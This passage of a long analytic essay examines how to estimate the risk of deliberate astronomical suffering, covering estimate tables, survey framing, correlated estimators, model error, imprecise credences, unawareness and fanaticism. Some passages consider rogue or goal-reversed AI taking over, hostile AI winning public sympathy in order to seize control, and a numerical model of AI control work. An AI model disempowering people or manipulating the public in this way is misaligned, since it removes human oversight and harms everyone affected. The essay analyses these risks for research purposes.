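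Caplan's 5% could help estimate the probability of lasting power in the four-factor formula, but the two probabilities differ. A totalitarian government might not want anyone to suffer. It could also last a thousand years but fall before anyone settled space, and so control only a tiny fraction of the resources civilisation ever uses. His estimate also leaves out small cruel powers that survive in a divided world.

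### The estimates side by side

| Source | What the estimate is about | Period | Deliberate harm separate? | Figure or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | S-risks compared with extinction-type risks | None given | No | About 100 times less likely |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction | None given | No | Much less likely than extinction |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering far beyond all past suffering on Earth | None given | No | About as likely as extinction |
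| Center for Reducing Suffering | Any s-risk | None given | No | Too likely to neglect |
| Althaus and colleagues, 2026 | Main source of expected future suffering | Long-term future | Yes | Plausibly deliberate harm |
| Tomasik | Space colonisation causes more suffering than it prevents | None given | No | 72%, if it happens |
| Stafforini, *My beliefs* | Colonisation leads to more suffering than happiness | None given | No | 1%, if it happens |
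| Stafforini, *My beliefs* | Colonisation leads to more suffering than before | None given | No | 99%, if it happens |
| Stafforini, *My beliefs, updated* | Colonisation causes "net suffering" | None given | No | 10%, if it happens |
| Gloor | Room to create extreme happiness compared with room to prevent extreme suffering | Long-term future | No | About 100 to 1 |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Expected value of preventing extinction | Long-term future | No | Positive |
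| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years or more | Emerges within 1,000 years | No | 5% |

Most of these rows can't be compared with each other. The first three all use extinction as a benchmark, but their definitions of the bad outcome differ. Tomasik's 72% and Stafforini's 99% are estimates of nearly the same thing, and both imply that suffering is likely to increase. Neither can be compared with Stafforini's 1% or 10%, which also depend on how much happiness there will be. Gloor's ratio describes what people could achieve, so even if it is exactly right, the probability of an s-risk could take many different values.

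Combining rows doesn't give the expected amount of deliberate suffering either. Caplan's 5% can't be multiplied by an estimate expressed only as "plausibly", and Christiano's ratio doesn't measure how much suffering an s-risk would involve. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge keeps its own database, and its *Key concepts* advises against combining estimates without checking how they might interact, and against repeating them as if they were facts.

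### Percentages, odds and the smallest answer

People may give very different answers about the same risk depending on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that asking members of the public for odds (such as "1 in 10,000") instead of percentages changed their risk estimates by orders of magnitude.

To see how this can happen, suppose 60 people in a group of 100 think some disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, and the other 40 think it has a 2% chance. If a questionnaire asks for a whole-number percentage, the 60 write 1% because they don't want to call the disaster impossible.

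| Question format | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ("1 in X") | 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| Whole-number percentage | 1% | 1.4% |

Changing the format multiplies the median by 10,000 but less than doubles the mean, because the mean depends mostly on the 40 people who gave high answers in both cases. Anyone using such a survey to estimate expected suffering should therefore report both. The median and mean can also differ widely in real forecasts. In July 2019, Metaculus users' median probability that no humans would be alive in 2100 was 1%, while the mean was 8%.

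Asking for odds can also mislead, so the lower figure it produces is not necessarily more accurate. Someone who thinks "this will never happen" may type a large number without considering whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Others may forget that in "1 in X", a larger X means a smaller chance. Examples can also influence the answer, since someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning may pick a number near them.

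Splitting up a question can make the rounding problem worse. Suppose a survey lists ten routes to an s-risk, and someone answers 1% for each because it is the smallest answer that feels respectable. If the routes are independent, the combined chance is 9.6%, yet the same person might have answered 1% if asked about all s-risks together. The argument that s-risks have many possible causes is vulnerable to this problem whenever the probabilities come from a questionnaire and not from separate evidence about each cause.

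The 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk may show some of this rounding. The median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and the same chance that it would cause human extinction. These answers are consistent only if almost every AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Some participants may have believed this, since an AI that could kill a billion people might well be unstoppable. Others may have chosen 5% because it seemed a suitable number for a serious and unlikely event.

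People's estimates of a risk don't always change with the time period as arithmetic would predict. In one survey of 395 Americans, the median chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. If the risk were the same every year, 5% within a century would imply about 2.5% within 50 years and 23% within 500. The 500-year answer is close to this, but the 50-year answer is less than half the implied figure. The respondents might have expected the danger to peak in the second half of the century, though it seems more likely that they chose round numbers that felt right for each period. A question about s-risks that gives no period leaves each person to choose one, which could be a century or a billion years.

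Experts' estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. A 2017 survey of AI researchers found apparent inconsistencies in their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive when the question changed slightly. Ord estimates existential risk over the next century at about one in six if humanity responds to the dangers as he expects, but about one in three if it carries on as it is now. A reader who didn't know about these assumptions could think the two figures came from people who disagreed.

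The slider in the survey on hell could have a similar weakness. If it moved in whole percentage points, anyone who thought that only a few people deserve endless pain had to choose between 0% and 1%. If the survey had asked for a number of people instead, the median might have been much lower, and fewer participants might have met all the conditions.

### Estimators who know one another

Agreement among estimates is good evidence only if the estimators reached their views separately. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length.

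Even fewer people study s-risks, and 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 work explicitly on reducing them. Many of the authors in the table have worked together. Sotala and Gloor wrote their paper at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The same organisation published Tomasik's essay and DiGiovanni's guide, which takes its definition of s-risks from Althaus and Gloor. Althaus has also written with Baumann, whose three types of s-risk appear in the 80,000 Hours introduction. Jacy Reese Anthis credits the lists of Tomasik and Stafforini as part of the inspiration for his personal list of probabilities, *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021, updated March 2026).

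Shared influences make a group's average much less informative. If n estimates are equally uncertain and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to just under 2, so adding more people from the same circle would hardly help.

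The organisations devoted to s-risks rate them higher than Christiano and 80,000 Hours do. This may be because people who choose to study a danger tend to have thought it was serious already. It may also be because these organisations have looked at more of the ways s-risks could happen. We can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right, because the people who have studied the subject longest are also the most likely to have started out worried.

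Estimates can differ enormously even on subjects that many more people have studied. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next 100 years at about 3%, while Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance that synthetic biology will permanently end civilisation or human life in the same period at 0.0001%. The outcomes are similar, but the estimates differ by a factor of 30,000. Estimates can also differ widely when people use the same basic model. David Denkenberger built a model of how much a global food shortage would harm humanity's long-term prospects, and Anders Sandberg adapted it with his own inputs. For a 10% fall in agricultural production, their results were 0.15% and 0.00023% per year, which differ by a factor of about 650.

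Some estimators also say their own numbers are unstable. Christiano estimated in 2019 that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he called his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again. MacAskill estimated the chance that we live at the most important time in history and wrote that his range felt "very unstable".

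Some of this is avoidable. Aird offers a blank version of his spreadsheet so that people can record their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has described one of his estimates as his opinion before taking other people's views into account, which makes it more useful for averaging with other estimates.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) finds no single best way to estimate such risks, but recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. They give their first answers without influence from the group, and the later rounds let them correct mistakes. For s-risks, though, most of the available experts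 would have read the same few papers, so including historians of atrocity or specialists in authoritarian states would probably add more independent information than including another longtermist.

### Why nobody can be scored

If it rains on half of the days to which a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, she learns that her estimates were too low. The usual measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

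This works badly for very unlikely events. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. Telling which forecaster is better would take many similar cases. If 300 independent disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none did, so we would need roughly 300 cases without a disaster to seriously doubt the 1% forecast. Testing a 0.1% forecast this way would take about 3,000.

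We can check forecasts of s-risks against only one case, the actual future, and the result might not be known for thousands or millions of years. Even then, one outcome would be little help in judging a forecast of 1%, because if no s-risk ever happened, forecasts of 1% and one in a billion would both look sensible.

Testing forecasters first on elections or wars over the next year or two may not show how well they can predict the distant future, and research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that experts are often unreliable even a few years ahead. More relevant test questions might be whether a fanatical movement will take over a country with advanced AI by 2035, or whether AI systems in realistic negotiations will carry out threats when doing so harms their own interests. Those questions will be settled within the forecasters' lifetimes, but they mostly concern who gains power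 and who makes threats. The answers would reveal very little about how much of a galaxy's resources a cruel ruler would use to make others suffer.

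## Why the total is unstable and whether one number is justified

Suppose we think each of the four factors is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%. The first factor is itself a probability, so in its case we are unsure which of three probability estimates is right. If the factors are independent, there are 81 equally likely combinations. The median product is 0.01% of the worst possible suffering, but the mean is about 1.9%, roughly 190 times the median.

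| Product of the four factors | Combinations, out of 81 | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 10% | 4 | 26% |
| 1% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1% |
| 0.01% or less | 50 | 0.1% |

Expected suffering is a mean, so it depends mostly on rare combinations of high values. Two thirds of it comes from the case in which all four factors are 100%. To estimate it, we therefore have to judge the top of each range, where we have the least evidence. For example, nobody has data that could distinguish a devoted share of 50% from one of 100%. Yet if the highest value of each factor were 50% instead of 100%, the mean would fall elevenfold, to 0.17%, while the median would only halve, to 0.005%.

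The factors may also depend on each other. If all four always had the same value (1%, 10% or 100%), the worst case would have a chance of one in three instead of one in 81. They could also offset each other. If a control share of 100% always came with a devoted share of 1%, 10% with 10%, and 1% with 100%, and the other two factors offset each other in the same way, the product would always be 0.01%.

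| How the factors relate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| They offset each other in pairs | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| They are independent | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| They move together | 0.01% | 33% |

Two people could agree about each factor and still differ by a factor of more than 3,000 in how much suffering they expect, because they disagree about how the factors are related. The mean is 1.9% if the factors are independent, but rises to 5% if there is a 10% chance that they move together and a 90% chance that they are independent.

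### Why the factors may move together

One fanatical ruler could raise several factors at once. If his hatred has no limit, he has a reason to keep expanding, to spend most of what he controls on causing suffering, and to look for ways to cause more of it per unit of energy. The same is true of an AI system whose goal was accidentally reversed. Technology could also link the factors, since the AI that keeps a regime in power might also run digital victims efficiently.

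Other influences weaken the correlation between the factors. Dogmatic rulers make mistakes that help their rivals, and resources used to cause suffering can't be used for growth. But these influences depend on competition, and a ruler who controls everything has no rivals to exploit his mistakes or outgrow him. The factors are therefore most likely to be correlated in the cases that contribute most to the mean.

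Multiplying the average of each factor can greatly understate the expected total when the same rare cases are high on every factor. Suppose that 99 of every 100 groups of destroyers with lasting power control 1% of all resources, spend 0.1% of that on causing suffering, and reach a severity fraction of 1%. The hundredth group controls all resources, spends 90% of them on causing suffering, and reaches a severity fraction of 50%. The average control share is about 2%, the average devoted share 1%, and the average severity fraction 1.5%, which multiply to about three millionths. Multiplying the three figures for each group first and then averaging the results gives 0.45%, about 1,500 times as much.

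The product is correct if we weight the devoted share by the resources each group controls, and the severity fraction by the resources each group devotes. The three averages are then 2%, 45% and 50%. The hundredth group almost entirely determines the last two. Experts asked about each factor separately would probably answer for typical destroyers, so it would be safer to ask them about whole scenarios.

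### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate depends on an argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is

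P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The physicist Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017),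 but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a theory, in the model that applies the theory, and in the calculations. An estimate of deliberate suffering could contain each kind of error. The theory that people rarely seek suffering as an end might be false, the four-factor model might leave out an important kind of agent, and someone might count the same suffering twice. Suppose the argument from motives implies that destroyers have a 1 in a million chance of gaining lasting power. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and their chance would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is about 51 in a million.

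The same reasoning applies to the other factors. Punishing a fixed list of people might take 10^−15 of a large civilisation's resources. But if there is a 1% chance that we have misjudged the punisher and he would spend 10% of his resources on new victims, the expected share of resources used to cause suffering is 0.1%, a trillion times as high.

Error could lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it. But it can barely lower an estimate of one in a billion, and could raise it a great deal. The opposite is true of estimates near 100%. The 33% in the table above is high enough that doubts about the model could easily lower it.

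How much to raise a tiny estimate depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it fails, and there may be no evidence about that chance. In the original example, the overall probability is one in a million if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but only two in a billion if it is one in a million. A low figure may be right for a very specific outcome, such as a regime that devotes a whole galaxy to torment, because most of the ways an argument can fail don't result in that outcome.

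A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 1,000,000. But if both rely on the same assumption about motives, a mistake in that assumption could undermine both.

### A range in place of a number

If the evidence doesn't settle how to weigh these possibilities, one response is to hold a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, instead of a single number. Someone who does this might say only that expected suffering is between 0.01% and 33% of the maximum. This differs from being unsure which figure is correct, because someone who could assign a probability to each figure could average them into a single number.

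One argument for imprecision is that we have much better evidence for some probabilities than for others. If a coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, we have good evidence for a credence of about 83% that the next toss will be heads. We have no comparable evidence for a particular number for deliberate suffering over millions of years. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, suggests that we should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely.

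Choosing a neutral starting point doesn't solve the problem, because several look like fair ways to represent complete ignorance, and they give different means. If we spread our belief evenly over every total from 0% to 100%, the mean is 50%. If we spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, from 10^−8 to 1, the mean is 5.4%. If we lower the bottom of that range to 10^−16, the mean falls to 2.7%.

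Evidence about forecasting also suggests that we know very little. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025), an essay on how little we can know about the value of the long-term future, notes that the International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts look only about two years ahead. The most accurate forecasters' error is roughly twice as large a year before an event as it is just before it. Kruus concludes that even these forecasters would probably do no better than chance when predicting a century ahead.

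That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's data falls towards chance after several years but remains significantly above it. Setting rough limits on a total is also easier than predicting an event. We can be fairly sure that expected deliberate suffering isn't 99% of the maximum, even if we can't predict who will govern any country in 2100.

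Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. His argument concerns bets that an agent considers one after another. Suppose the first bet wins 3 units if fanatics rule a great power in 2060 and loses 2 if they don't, while the second loses 2 if they do and wins 3 if they don't. Anyone who takes both gains 1 unit whatever happens. But for someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some values in that range and bad at others, so they may refuse both in turn and miss a certain gain.

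*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) answers a related argument by questioning its assumption that a choice should depend only on what is still ahead. Without this assumption, someone who remembers refusing the first bet can take that into account when deciding on the second. In the example, this would not recover the missed gain, because the first bet is no longer available. But people who know in advance that both bets are coming can plan to take both. The credences of perfectly rational agents may also be a poor guide for people who can't work out what their evidence supports.

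Ranges can also be too wide. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that a credence covering everything from 0 to 1 can prevent learning. Someone who began this way with an urn of unknown marbles might draw a hundred green ones and still be unable to say anything about the next, because the range would include starting beliefs so extreme that the draws barely changed them. Similarly, someone who allowed every possible total for deliberate suffering might learn nothing from an experiment showing that AI training rarely produces spite. A useful range has to exclude some possibilities from the start, and people will disagree about where to set its limits.

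A range can still settle some decisions. Suppose one project would reduce expected deliberate suffering by a tenth, and another would certainly prevent 0.1% of the maximum possible suffering. If expected deliberate suffering is 0.01% of the maximum, the first project prevents 0.001%, and if it is 33%, the first project prevents 3.3%. Neither project is better across the whole range. But if the second project prevented only 0.0001%, the first would be better at every value in the range, so using a single number would do no harm. In the original case, the decision would depend on which number was chosen, and reporting only that number would hide how arbitrary the decision was.

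### Possibilities nobody has thought of

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that the problem is more serious than a wide range of estimates. "Unawareness" means that some consequences of our actions have not occurred to anyone, and that we imagine others only vaguely. For example, "malevolent people take over" covers both a ruler who torments a few thousand enemies and one who fills galaxies with victims. Even if we knew the exact probability of a malevolent takeover, we would not know how bad to expect it to be.

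DiGiovanni's argument concerns impartial altruists, who care about everyone an action affects, however distant. They need a reason to expect better consequences overall to prefer one action to another on those grounds. If their understanding of the consequences is too vague, any such expectation is arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is that vague, and concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to choose any action over another. We can still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

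Extrapolating from the possibilities we know about could mislead us, because they are not a random sample. Researchers may be more likely to notice scenarios that they find interesting, or that make their own work look useful. Cruel dictators are easy to imagine because history and fiction are full of them, so we might pay too much attention to them and too little to a type of agent that has never existed. The bias could also run the other way, with people missing scenarios because they avoid thinking about such horrible outcomes.

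DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because this balance would not survive new discoveries. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that the campaign could help hostile AI systems win public sympathy and take over. This should change what the campaigner expects from possibilities not yet discovered, but it is unclear in which direction or by how much. In any case, cancelling out could apply only to the effects of an action. The total amount of deliberate suffering can't fall below zero, so good surprises can't balance bad ones within it.

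Critics also object that ordinary decisions have unknown consequences. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks we can trust our judgement when we understand a situation well and have often succeeded in similar ones. Neither is true of the distant future, where new considerations have repeatedly reversed people's views about what would help. The distinction is plausible, but it doesn't give an exact point where trust should end. For example, preventing a coup next year is more familiar than shaping a civilisation in space, but part of the reason to prevent the coup may be its effect on that civilisation.

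Another essay, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, accepts that unawareness is a serious problem but recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions rather than from total welfare. A person could then campaign against torture in a particular prison without first estimating how the campaign would affect other galaxies. This approach helps people decide what to do, but it doesn't provide an estimate of total suffering.

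### Whether every choice implies a number

A government deciding whether to spend money on preventing cruel regimes makes a choice even if it does nothing. Many people conclude that it must be using a probability, whether or not it admits this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, similarly argues that there is no alternative to using rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

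But a choice reveals much less about someone's beliefs than a numerical estimate does. Suppose a donor can either prevent 1 unit of suffering for certain or fund a project that would prevent 10 million units if deliberate destroyers would gain power without it, and nothing if they would not. A donor who maximises expected value and chooses the project must think that destroyers have more than a one-in-10-million chance of gaining power. That choice is consistent with a probability of one in a million or 10%. The donor might also have chosen the project for another reason, such as a promise to a friend.

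DiGiovanni similarly replies that having to choose doesn't show that impartial altruism favours either option. Some critics add that people with precise probabilities make better decisions in practice, but he objects that these critics usually assume precise probabilities when they judge which decisions are better. Economists have often assumed that people always act as if they had probabilities, but an article from SUERF, a European finance association, rejects this as a description of all uncertainty.

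Stating a number still lets other people see disagreements, check the arithmetic and notice when someone has changed their mind. A number with its assumptions attached is useful for this even if no decision should rest on it alone.

### Whether strategies are as uncertain as outcomes

Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, gives a more hopeful reply. Chess players can't predict how a game will unfold, but they know it is usually a bad idea to lose pieces for nothing. Politicians and engineers also find good strategies without predicting events in detail. Vinding accepts that aims covering all sentient beings involve more uncertainty, but still expects us to be less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes.

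Because the estimate multiplies four factors, we can compare some projects without knowing the total. Suppose one project would reduce the probability of lasting power by a fifth, and an equally expensive project would reduce it by a tenth. If neither affects anything else, the first is twice as good whatever the control share, devoted share and severity fraction are. We would need the total to compare either project with one that would reduce incidental suffering or help people alive today.

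The chess analogy is also weak because chess players know which moves tend to work from the results of millions of games, while nobody has ever seen how an attempt to improve the distant future turned out. We may therefore be less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes and still not know whether a strategy helps.

Vinding recommends building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering, persuading society to care more about suffering, and promoting cooperation. All three seem likely to help, but each could also do harm. Greater concern for suffering makes society a better target for threats. Cooperation makes it easier to agree on a ban on torture, but it could also let a minority of destroyers trade for distant resources that nobody else wants. Vinding accepts that promising strategies can prove harmful, but warns that too much hesitation also has drawbacks.

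### When the direction of the effect is unclear

Jim Buhler analyzes reducing the power of sadists relative to everyone else as a way to reduce deliberate suffering. The analysis uses two questions that DiGiovanni credits to Anni Leskelä. The first is whether an intervention would change its target in the intended direction without worse side effects. The second is whether changing the target would be good overall.

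On the first question, Buhler is mainly concerned that research and warnings about sadism could spread the ideas that encourage it. He thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so there may be more room to raise the risk than to lower it. For example, if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a campaign's safeguards reduce it by a quarter, publicity that adds more than 1 in 40,000 would make the campaign harmful overall. But publicity might also convince people that sadism is horrible and lead some people with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. Buhler suggests looking for historical data on whether such traits became more or less common after they became well known.

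The second question arises because interventions rarely change only one thing. The risk depends on how much power people have to cause vast suffering and on the sadists' share of that power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some group will gain enough power, and a 4% chance that such a group would be sadistic, for a combined risk of 0.4%. Personality tests for leaders halve the 4% to 2%. But the public trusts leaders who have passed and removes other checks on them, so the 10% rises to 25%. The combined risk rises to 0.5%, even though the tests worked. The chance of a powerful group that isn't sadistic also rises, from 9.6% to 24.5%, and some of those groups might cause suffering through indifference.

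These numbers are invented, and tests might instead make people more cautious about power. Buhler thinks researchers need to investigate the possible side effects of reducing sadists' influence before anyone can be confident that it would help, but he doesn't conclude that it would be harmful.

DiGiovanni uses a numerical model to make a similar point about AI control, meaning work to keep AI systems from disempowering people. In one version, this work makes a future under rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes a future under benevolent humans 1 point more likely, a future under malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and other futures 0.9 points more likely. The rogue AI future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the others 0. The work raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058 if the benevolent future has a value of 2, but lowers it by 0.0122 if that value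 is only 0.2.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the ranges in this model are guesses. Ranges wide enough to include both answers will always leave the sign uncertain, so the model can't prove that real interventions are this hard to judge. It does show how much a small side effect can matter. In the favourable version, the 0.1-point rise in the chance of a malevolent future hardly affects the result, because that future has a value of only −0.2. If its value were below −6, the work would do more harm than good. People who think the worst futures are far worse than the best are good could easily assign it such a value.

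### Letting tiny probabilities decide

The Center for Reducing Suffering uses Pascal's mugging to show how tiny probabilities can dominate a decision. In this story, a stranger promises to pay Pascal an infinite sum tomorrow if he hands over $100 today. If the promise has any chance of being true, the expected gain seems infinite. Philosophers call the willingness to let tiny probabilities dominate decisions "fanaticism", though the term has nothing to do with ideological fanatics.

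Vast suffering raises the same problem. Suppose the four factors are independent, and each has a 1% chance of being 100% and a 99% chance of being 0.1%. The most likely total is then one in a trillion, but the mean is about 15 in a billion. More than two thirds of the mean comes from the case in which all four factors are 100%, which has a probability of one in 100 million.

One way to resist the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but the Center for Reducing Suffering notes that any threshold seems somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on how we group the possibilities. In the example, there are four ways for exactly three factors to be 100%. Each has a probability of just under one in a million, but their combined probability is about four in a million.

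| With a threshold of one in a million | Expected fraction of the worst possible |
|---|---|
| Ignore nothing | 15 in a billion |
| Ignore the case with four factors at 100%, and group the four cases with three at 100% | 4.6 in a billion |
| Ignore the case with four factors at 100%, and ignore each of the four cases with three at 100% | 0.6 in a billion |

Choosing to describe the four cases separately reduces the answer sevenfold, though nothing about the world has changed.

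A step-by-step argument also supports taking tiny probabilities seriously. It seems reasonable to give up the certainty of preventing some suffering for a 99% chance of preventing a thousand times as much. It seems equally reasonable to repeat the trade, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the amount of suffering we could prevent by 1,000. After 2,000 steps, we would have exchanged certain success for a chance of about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to reject at least one step, although each seems reasonable. The argument against lexical views has the same structure.

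Those who reject fanaticism can reply that no sensible person would pay the mugger, so at least one step in the argument must be wrong. They can add that a fanatical decision-maker is easy to exploit, since anyone can invent a larger threat. Model error makes this worse, because an argument against an extreme scenario always has some chance of being flawed. That doesn't mean every imagined disaster deserves attention, since responding to two invented scenarios may require opposite actions, and a flaw in the argument against one is no evidence against the other.

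We might not need to settle this dispute to assess the risk of deliberate suffering. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI at present, because people who warn of disaster give probabilities that are far from tiny. Some published guesses at the probability of s-risks are also far above one in a million. However, the chance that one person's action makes the difference can be much smaller than the risk itself. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a donation reduces it by one part in 10 million, the donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the disaster. A million equally effective donations would together have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Whether the threshold applies may therefore depend on whether we judge donors individually or as a group.

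In Tarsney's models of longtermism in general, trying to improve the distant future looks better than helping people sooner if we simply maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. But on some plausible views about the world, that result depends heavily on those probabilities.

The two sides would set different priorities. Someone who maximises expected value should concentrate on the cases where all the factors are high, such as a sadist with sole control of advanced AI or a powerful system with a reversed goal, even if each is very unlikely. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities should put more effort into likelier harms, including torture by existing regimes and the suffering of farmed animals. They could still try to stop a dictator from using AI to seize a powerful state, because the chance of that is not tiny.

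Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't solve the problem of unawareness, though. Vague possibilities can be quite likely, and we may still not know whether a particular action would make them better or worse.
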